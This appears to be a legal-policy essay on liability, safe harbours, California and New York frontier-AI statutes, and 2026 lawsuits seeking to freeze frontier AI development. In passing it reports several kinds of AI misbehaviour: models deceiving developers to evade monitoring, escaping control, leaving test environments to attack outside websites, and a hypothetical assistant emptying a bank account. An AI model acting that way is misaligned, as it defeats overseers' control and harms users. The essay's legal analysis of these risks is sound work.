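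These questions are useful, but they come from only two case studies, and the second question is hard to answer for some of the most important defendants. A laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible creates a risk of a pandemic, but its supporters say the work will help prevent one. AI developers make similar claims about their safety research. Leach writes that worries about discouraging protective work vanish when the defendant is the one creating the risk, but this is too simple for a defendant that may also be reducing it. A court would have to compare the two effects, and it should give little weight to a protective purpose that the defendant cannot support with evidence.

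### Negligence and strict liability for AI

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for foundation models (AI systems that people use for many different tasks), partly because negligence takes more account of benefits that go to people other than the developer.

Suppose a model will bring its users $100 million in benefits, and the developer can collect $30 million of that in fees. Even with every reasonable precaution, people will misuse the model and cause an expected $50 million of damage. The release is worth a net $50 million to society. If the developer is strictly liable for all of the damage, it expects to lose $20 million and does not release the model. Under negligence, a court can consider the benefits to users when deciding whether the release was reasonable, and a careful developer owes nothing.

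This is a good reason not to rush into strict liability for every harm that AI causes, but it is less persuasive for catastrophes. If the remaining risk in the example included a one-in-10,000 chance of a $16 trillion loss, the release would not be worthwhile for society, however careful the developer was. Negligence law might still allow it, because courts seldom ask whether someone should have engaged in an activity at all. A legislature could keep negligence for ordinary harms and use strict liability and licensing for a short list of catastrophic ones.

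Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove in some cases. If a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a serious human wrong, or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect, he thinks the claimant should be able to put her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. For example, someone whose AI assistant emptied her bank account would not have to identify the developer's mistake in training it. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful. This change would help claimants with good cases without making developers pay for every accident.

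Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, is more sceptical of tort law in general. He objects that courts would make AI policy slowly and unpredictably, one case at a time, and that judges and juries lack the technical knowledge to do it well. He would let developers opt in to standards set by private bodies under government oversight, and would protect those that do from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. His objection to unpredictability is strong, because a company cannot adjust its precautions to a rule it learns only after an accident. But his proposal works only if the private bodies are strict, and they may have a reason to set easy standards if they compete for developers' business.

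### Safe harbours

Ball proposes a form of safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they followed a particular standard. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) explains when such a rule makes sense. It assumes that courts sometimes make mistakes and that an activity is worth more to society than to the company doing it. A company with a safe design may give up a useful project because a court might wrongly find it liable. If a regulator classifies designs in advance and limits the liability of the companies it approves, more useful projects go ahead.

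If the regulator never approves an unsafe design, approval should remove liability completely. If it sometimes does, approval should remove all liability only if the activity is worth having even when a company with an unsafe design takes no extra precautions. Suppose a nuclear plant is worth $1 billion to society, and an unsafe plant has a 1 percent chance of a $50 billion accident. The expected loss is $500 million, so society still gains from the plant and approval should remove all liability. If the accident would cost $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion. Approval should then only reduce the damages a company owes, so that some companies with unsafe designs still decide not to build.

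American law is inconsistent on this point. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that federal approval blocks lawsuits over medical devices, but in 2009 it decided that approval does not block lawsuits over drugs. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think full protection from lawsuits might be efficient for some very beneficial medicines, but not for cars or aircraft.

By the same reasoning, approval should rarely give full protection to an activity that could cause a catastrophe, because the expected loss from carrying it out carelessly will often exceed the benefits. Reducing the damages is only a partial answer, because the model does not cover defendants who cannot pay, and a company that would go bankrupt under full damages may also go bankrupt under half of them. For catastrophic risks, it seems better to protect approved companies from some claims for damages but still allow injunctions and regulatory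 orders against them.

The standard also has to keep up with new knowledge. If following trade custom had been a safe harbour in 1928, the owners of the tugs without radios would have owed nothing. Legislators can reduce the risk of protecting outdated practices by giving each standard an expiry date and withdrawing protection from a company that learns of a danger the standard does not cover.

### Combining the conditions

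Each of the main conditions that courts and scholars have proposed for liability protects some harmless acts and misses some dangerous ones.

| Condition | Harmless acts it protects | Dangerous acts it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An understood mechanism | Acts that only a fanciful theory condemns | Acts whose danger nobody can yet explain |
| Prevention that does not cost too much | Acts that would be very expensive to make safer | Acts whose benefits a court overestimates |
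| Recklessness | Honest mistakes | Acts by people who sincerely dismiss the danger |

A law that requires all three conditions can easily stop too little. Suppose that each condition alone covers 70 percent of dangerous projects and 30 percent of harmless ones, and that the conditions' errors are independent. Only 34 percent of dangerous projects would meet all three conditions, along with about 3 percent of harmless ones. Of the original 100 projects, the law would stop about three dangerous and two harmless ones, almost the same result as the high threshold.

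If the law required any two of the three conditions, it would stop about eight dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones. The low threshold would stop as many dangerous projects but eight more harmless ones. In reality, the improvement would be smaller because the mistakes would overlap. But the calculation supports weighing the conditions together, at least when an agency decides whether to delay a project. For example, a danger that scientists only partly understand may justify a precaution that costs almost nothing. A criminal court should still require recklessness, because a strong case on the other two conditions does not make an honest mistake blameworthy.

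### Injunctions instead of damages

An injunction works even against a defendant with no money, and a temporary one reduces the cost of stopping a harmless project by mistake. Suppose the court delays each project for a year while researchers find out whether it is dangerous, and the delay costs a tenth of the project's value. Delaying the 25 extra harmless projects, each worth $100 million, then costs $250 million instead of the $2.5 billion lost by banning them. The low threshold is worthwhile as long as the harm from a dangerous project exceeds half the value of a harmless one.

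That calculation assumes that the study gives the right answer and that the delay does not ruin the project. A small laboratory might lose its funding or staff within the year. A company could also request an injunction only to delay a rival. Courts can discourage such requests by making a claimant with a commercial interest pay for the delay if the case proves baseless.

Injunctions also do not stop dangers that nobody outside the laboratory knows about. Even a well-informed claimant may not protect anyone else, because, as Kaplow points out, a defendant facing a possible injunction will often pay the claimant to drop the case. A neighbour who sued to stop a virus experiment might accept $1 million and move away, leaving everyone else exposed to the risk. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a judge to approve any settlement and allowing a public authority to take over the case.

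## Statutes and lawsuits on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

Nonprofits and state governments have begun asking American courts for injunctions against the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their suits rely mainly on old laws about nuisance and unfair business practices. The new statutes on frontier AI require companies to plan for catastrophic risks and report on them, but do not prohibit creating such risks.

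### The California and New York statutes

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but it did not become law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have barred developers from releasing one if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

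California's SB 1047 would have made releasing a dangerous model a violation in itself. The state attorney general could have sued over a violation that posed an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", even if nobody was hurt. The penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

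A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a very large loss. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
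- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list works like a requirement that the mechanism be understood, except that legislators chose the mechanisms in advance. A danger that arises in another way, such as gradual, irreversible dependence on AI, falls outside the definition. The definition also sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. "Materially contribute" seems to require less than but-for causation, so the definition could still cover a developer even if a terrorist did most of the work of causing the harm.

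Creating a catastrophic risk does not violate SB 53. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit such risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

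The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That equals the expected loss from a one-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage, so the maximum penalty is less than the expected loss from any greater risk.

SB 53 can punish a dangerous release indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute. If a company has promised not to release models above some level of danger and then releases one, the attorney general can seek a penalty before anyone is hurt. However, the company writes the promise itself and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification.

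New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced the ban with duties modelled on SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

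| Law | Loss that counts | Is creating the risk unlawful? | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | No, unless the developer breaks its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 people or $1 billion | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million |
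| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | No; it requires planning and reporting | $1 million, then $3 million |

There are reasonable arguments for the weaker laws. A company can tell whether it has filed a report, but it cannot be sure which risks a court will later call unreasonable. Reports also give regulators information they could not get otherwise, which Ramakrishnan considers essential. But under these laws a company can disclose a serious danger, follow its own lenient framework and go ahead.

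### Preemption, Europe and liability shields

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal them. By November 2026 Congress had "stopped short of regulating the technology", according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). State law therefore remains the main source of binding rules, although a new federal statute could change that quickly.

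In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove that an AI system caused their loss. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes software producers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury or property damage. Neither directive would let anyone claim compensation for a risk that has not yet caused harm.

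Some American bills would reduce liability even after a disaster. SB 3444, introduced in Illinois in 2026 with OpenAI's support, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

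Such a rule protects a careless developer only when the harm is enormous. If its model killed 99 people, their families could sue for negligence, but if it killed 100, they could not. A company with $500 billion can pay for a $1 billion accident, which weakens the defence some might offer that nobody could pay for the largest losses and that the threat of ruinous lawsuits would drive useful products off the market. The bill also fits the theory of safe harbours poorly. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument depends on a regulator classifying designs as safe, but the bill only requires the company to publish its own documents.

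### The suit of 12 November 2026

In November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking it to stop the development of more advanced AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

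The claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice is usually "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks some other law, so a claimant can borrow a rule from elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint describes five practices as unlawful:

1. making AI systems that recursively improve themselves;
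2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance. According to Swenson, they argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, and say the threat has forced them to divert money and staff from other work.

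According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the nonprofits want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most advanced one on the day they sued. The order would also forbid AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable AI. Because the nonprofits are not asking for damages, the remedy they seek does not depend on whether the companies could pay for a catastrophe.

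### Sierra Club v Exxon Mobil

In 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco considered the same combination of nuisance and unfair competition claims. The Sierra Club and other environmental nonprofits had sued Exxon Mobil over single-use plastic. They alleged that Exxon knew nobody could dispose of the plastic safely, promoted it as recyclable and left California's beaches and waterways polluted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* let the nuisance claim proceed and dismissed the unfair competition claim, but gave the plaintiffs 30 days to amend it. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

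Several parts of the ruling help the AI claimants. Only someone who has lost money or property can sue privately under the unfair competition statute, and the judge accepted that diverting resources to deal with the pollution counted as such a loss. This could help the nonprofits avoid two obstacles that have stopped other claimants. Federal standing rules do not bind a California court, and if the nonprofits can base an unfair competition claim on nuisance, they may not need the special injury that the claimants in *Golden*, the New York case about COVID-19, could not show.

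The companies can reply that the environmental groups were cleaning up pollution that already existed. An organisation that campaigns about AI safety may also be doing its ordinary work when it spends money on the issue. A group that had to abandon a planned project on another subject, such as children's use of social media, would have a better case. Only one claimant needs to succeed on this point.

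The reasons for dismissing the unfair competition claim are a more serious problem. The environmental groups had relied on wildlife statutes that forbid anyone to "permit" pollution to pass into state waters. The judge decided that Exxon could not have permitted this, since it no longer controlled the plastic after selling it. He also refused to interpret those statutes in line with nuisance law. He required the groups to link any "unfair" practice to a particular constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision. A general policy against harming the environment was not enough, he reasoned, because virtually all human activity harms it somehow.

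The hacking claim in the AI suit is the least vulnerable to this reasoning. Computer crime statutes already forbid unauthorised access, and a developer that runs an AI agent on its own servers has far more control over it than Exxon had over a discarded wrapper. The companies might still argue that those statutes require a guilty state of mind, and that they never intended their systems to break into anything. It is much harder to name a statute that forbids building artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits would probably have to rely on nuisance itself, which California defines by statute. The Exxon ruling does not settle whether they can.

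The companies can also point to the history of SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the governor vetoed it, and the state later enacted SB 53, a transparency law. Under a 1999 ruling by the Supreme Court of California, claimants cannot use the unfair competition law against conduct that the legislature has expressly allowed. Under the same ruling, however, the legislature does not allow conduct merely by failing to ban it. SB 53 does not say that a company may create any risk it discloses, and a veto is not a statute. The history still gives a judge good reason to hesitate before imposing a stricter rule than the one the governor rejected.

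Exxon also tried to strike allegations by invoking a California law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. The judge refused because the nonprofits were suing solely in the public interest, and he thought a parallel suit by the attorney general did not make theirs unnecessary. The AI companies may file the same motion, since much of the complaint against them consists of their executives' words. It would probably fail for the same reason, because an injunction would give the nonprofits no benefit that the public would not also receive.

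### Whether the companies increase the risk

The complaint cites statements by several of the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there is about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

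These remarks are about AI as a whole, so none of them measures an increase over a baseline. The effect of an injunction depends on what would happen if the five companies stopped. The table uses 25 percent as the risk on the present course and invented figures for the alternatives.

| If the five companies stop | Risk of a very bad outcome | Increase due to the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else continues | 0% | +25 points |
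| Others continue more slowly, with similar care | 20% | +5 points |
| Less careful developers take the lead | 30% | −5 points |

The companies' best defence is that the last row of the table is the realistic one, because a court in San Francisco cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from developing frontier AI. The Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation partly because it fears falling behind China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

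The nonprofits have partly dealt with this defence by suing all five companies together. Anthropic cannot argue that Google would take its place if the order also binds Google. A company that stops alone may lose its position to the others, and companies that agree to stop together may be accused of making an illegal agreement. According to Bot Mutiny, another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company that stops under a court order avoids both problems if its main rivals are bound too.

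The defence about foreign developers remains strong because the court cannot reach those developers. But it is a factual claim, and the companies should have to support it with evidence of how far behind the foreign developers are, how careful they are and how much they depend on copying American models. If foreign laboratories learn mainly from the five companies' releases, a freeze would slow them too.

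California's test of causation is easier for the nonprofits to meet than the doubling rule. In the second row of the table, the five companies account for 5 of the 25 points, or 20 percent of the risk. If they contribute equally, each accounts for only 4 percent, so none comes close to doubling it. But in a nuisance case the defendant's conduct only has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The judge in the Exxon case quoted an earlier ruling that even "a very minor force that does cause harm" qualifies, while an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" one does not. This is of limited help to the nonprofits, because the force must be one that "does cause harm," and the companies can say that a future catastrophe is still theoretical.

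### Whether the evidence is strong enough

An executive's forecast is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei did not define "really, really badly", which could include a dictatorship or mass unemployment as well as mass death. Musk's warning contains no number. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and he added that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, which makes the remark sound partly like a joke.

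A court can normally use a company's own statement as evidence against that company, but another defendant can object that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Google, for example, could object to the use of Amodei's estimate against it. The nonprofits will therefore need expert witnesses, and the companies will find experts who put the risk far lower.

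The executives' remarks are better evidence of what they could foresee. California courts give great weight to foreseeability when deciding proximate cause in nuisance cases. Exxon was accused of hiding what it knew, so the claimants had to uncover it. AI executives have discussed the danger in interviews, so they would have difficulty claiming they were unaware of it.

Probability is the harder issue, because American courts have traditionally refused to stop a future nuisance unless the harm is highly probable, and even a 25 percent chance would fail that test. In 1981, the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a toxic waste site in the village of Wilsonville and requiring its owner to remove the waste, although no one had yet been hurt. The majority found the harm highly probable. Justice Ryan wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough if the harm would be severe.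 His approach applies the rule of *Ethyl*, the leaded petrol case, to a private wrong, and the nonprofits need a similar rule to win their claim about the risk of extinction.

The nonprofits have an easier case on smaller harms. If AI systems have already broken into outside computers, the nonprofits can try to prove that this will probably happen again, without proving anything about a global catastrophe. But such proof supports a narrower order than the freeze they have requested, such as one requiring better containment during tests.

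### Whether the mechanism is understood

The complaint cites recent incidents in which AI systems left their testing environments and attacked outside websites. These incidents strengthen the case that a system could spread or gain resources beyond its developers' control, which is one of the least supported steps in the feared route to catastrophe. Previously, the evidence for that step consisted only of staged experiments and conjecture.

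But the last step, in which people cannot regain control and mass death follows, is still conjecture. The companies could fairly say that they detected the incidents, investigated them and regained control, as a working safety system should. The nonprofits could answer that regaining control after past failures does not guarantee regaining it after later ones, and that the systems are becoming more capable.

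Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of control problems substantial, but objects that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of the systems as an inability to control them. Engineers and doctors cannot fully predict how aircraft and medicines will behave either, but they can test and monitor them. This is a good objection to any argument based only on incomplete understanding. It is weaker where monitoring has failed, and it would be weaker still if a company could not explain why an incident happened or show that its new safeguards would prevent another.

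SB 53 helps the nonprofits somewhat, because it lists loss of control as one route to a catastrophic risk. A judge who called that mechanism fanciful would have to explain why California requires large companies to plan for it. But legislators may require a plan on much weaker evidence than a court should need before it stops an industry.

### Whether a freeze costs too much

A public nuisance in California is a "substantial and unreasonable" interference with a public right, so a court has to consider whether the companies' conduct is worth its dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that a freeze would cost society $1 trillion a year in lost benefits. If the danger is a disaster costing $16 trillion, Pielke's figure for COVID-19, the freeze would be worthwhile only if it cut the annual probability of the disaster by more than 6 percentage points. If the danger is the death of everyone alive,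 valued at $10 million each, cutting the annual probability by one in 80,000 would be enough.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the court takes the risk of extinction seriously. The companies can argue that AI may save many lives, for instance by speeding up medical research, and that a judge cannot reliably value discoveries nobody has made. Amodei's estimate implies a 75 percent chance that AI goes well, and a freeze would also delay the benefits of that outcome.

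After Florida asked for an injunction in September 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. This voluntary pause makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that any pause would be ruinous. The company can argue that its own pause makes a court order unnecessary, but that argument is weak if it alone decides when the pause ends, because competition gives it a reason to resume training early.

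The more convincing objection is that the proposed order is too broad. It would stop a company from building a more capable model even if it was demonstrably safer than the old one. "More capable" is also vague, since a new model may be better at chemistry and worse at programming. A court could instead delay each new model until independent experts have reviewed it. Suppose each year's delay for review costs $250 billion, a quarter of the cost of the freeze, and prevents half as much risk. The review would then prevent twice as much risk per dollar.

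### Florida v OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 over harm that he says ChatGPT has already done. The suit alleges that ChatGPT gave information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. Its ten counts are based on the state's consumer protection statute, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and it seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Altman is a defendant because, the state says, he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment.

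OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found no complete preemption. Complete preemption is rare and occurs when federal law displaces a state claim so thoroughly that the claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular parts of the claim.

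On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that addresses much more than the harm in the original suit. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. In the motion, he calls this a "rare request" because the defendants have publicly endorsed it, and writes that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November.

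Florida has some advantages over the nonprofits. A state can sue over a public nuisance without showing a special injury. Florida can also win on its original claims without proving that a catastrophe is likely, because a finding that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to harm himself would establish an ordinary injury to an identifiable victim.

The motion's weakness is the link between the injury and the remedy. A chatbot's bad advice to a teenager is a good reason for age checks and safer answers, but it is little evidence of whether a future model could escape its developers' control. To fill this gap, the motion relies on incidents involving autonomous agents and on a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the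 cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. They are still useful evidence of danger, as a laboratory's record of torn gloves and broken filters would be.

OpenAI has responded publicly that it will work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a version of the defence that someone else would do the same thing. It is stronger against Florida than against the nonprofits, because Florida is trying to stop only one of several competitors.

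Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over similar harms. They also want the court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, but there is no agreed test of whether a model is aligned. In practice, the order might amount to a ban unless the court set an acceptable level of risk and chose someone to measure it.

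### Nuisance and endangerment as existing law

*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a comment by the privacy organisation EPIC, argues for using existing law on the ground that "No law has an AI exemption." On this view, prosecutors and claimants do not have to wait for a statute on catastrophic AI, because general rules against endangering people already apply to everyone.

This is largely right for nuisance, as long as the claimant can show an interference that has begun or is sufficiently probable. Judges in California have applied nuisance law to lead paint, opioids and plastic, which are unlike the smells and blocked roads it first covered. In the Exxon ruling, the court also rejected the argument that a case about a harmful product has to be a product liability claim.

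Liability for criminal endangerment varies much more by state. New York's offence of reckless endangerment is close to the one in the Model Penal Code, and Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits in the San Francisco suit, has proposed using it against oil companies. A prosecutor could adapt that proposal to AI. Proving that executives knew of a risk would be easier, because they have talked about it publicly, but proving "a substantial risk of serious physical injury" would be harder, since an AI agent that breaks into a computer usually endangers data rather than lives.

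California has no general offence of reckless endangerment, so a prosecutor in San Francisco would need a narrower law, such as one on computer crime. Florida does have a broad offence, which punishes anyone who exposes another person to injury through "culpable negligence", even if no injury occurs. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Uthmeier had widened an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges before he sued the company. An endangerment charge would fit the development of superintelligence less well than it would fit a chatbot's help to a particular violent user, where the prosecutor could name the people at risk. But exposing someone to injury is only a second-degree misdemeanour in Florida, with a maximum of 60 days in jail.
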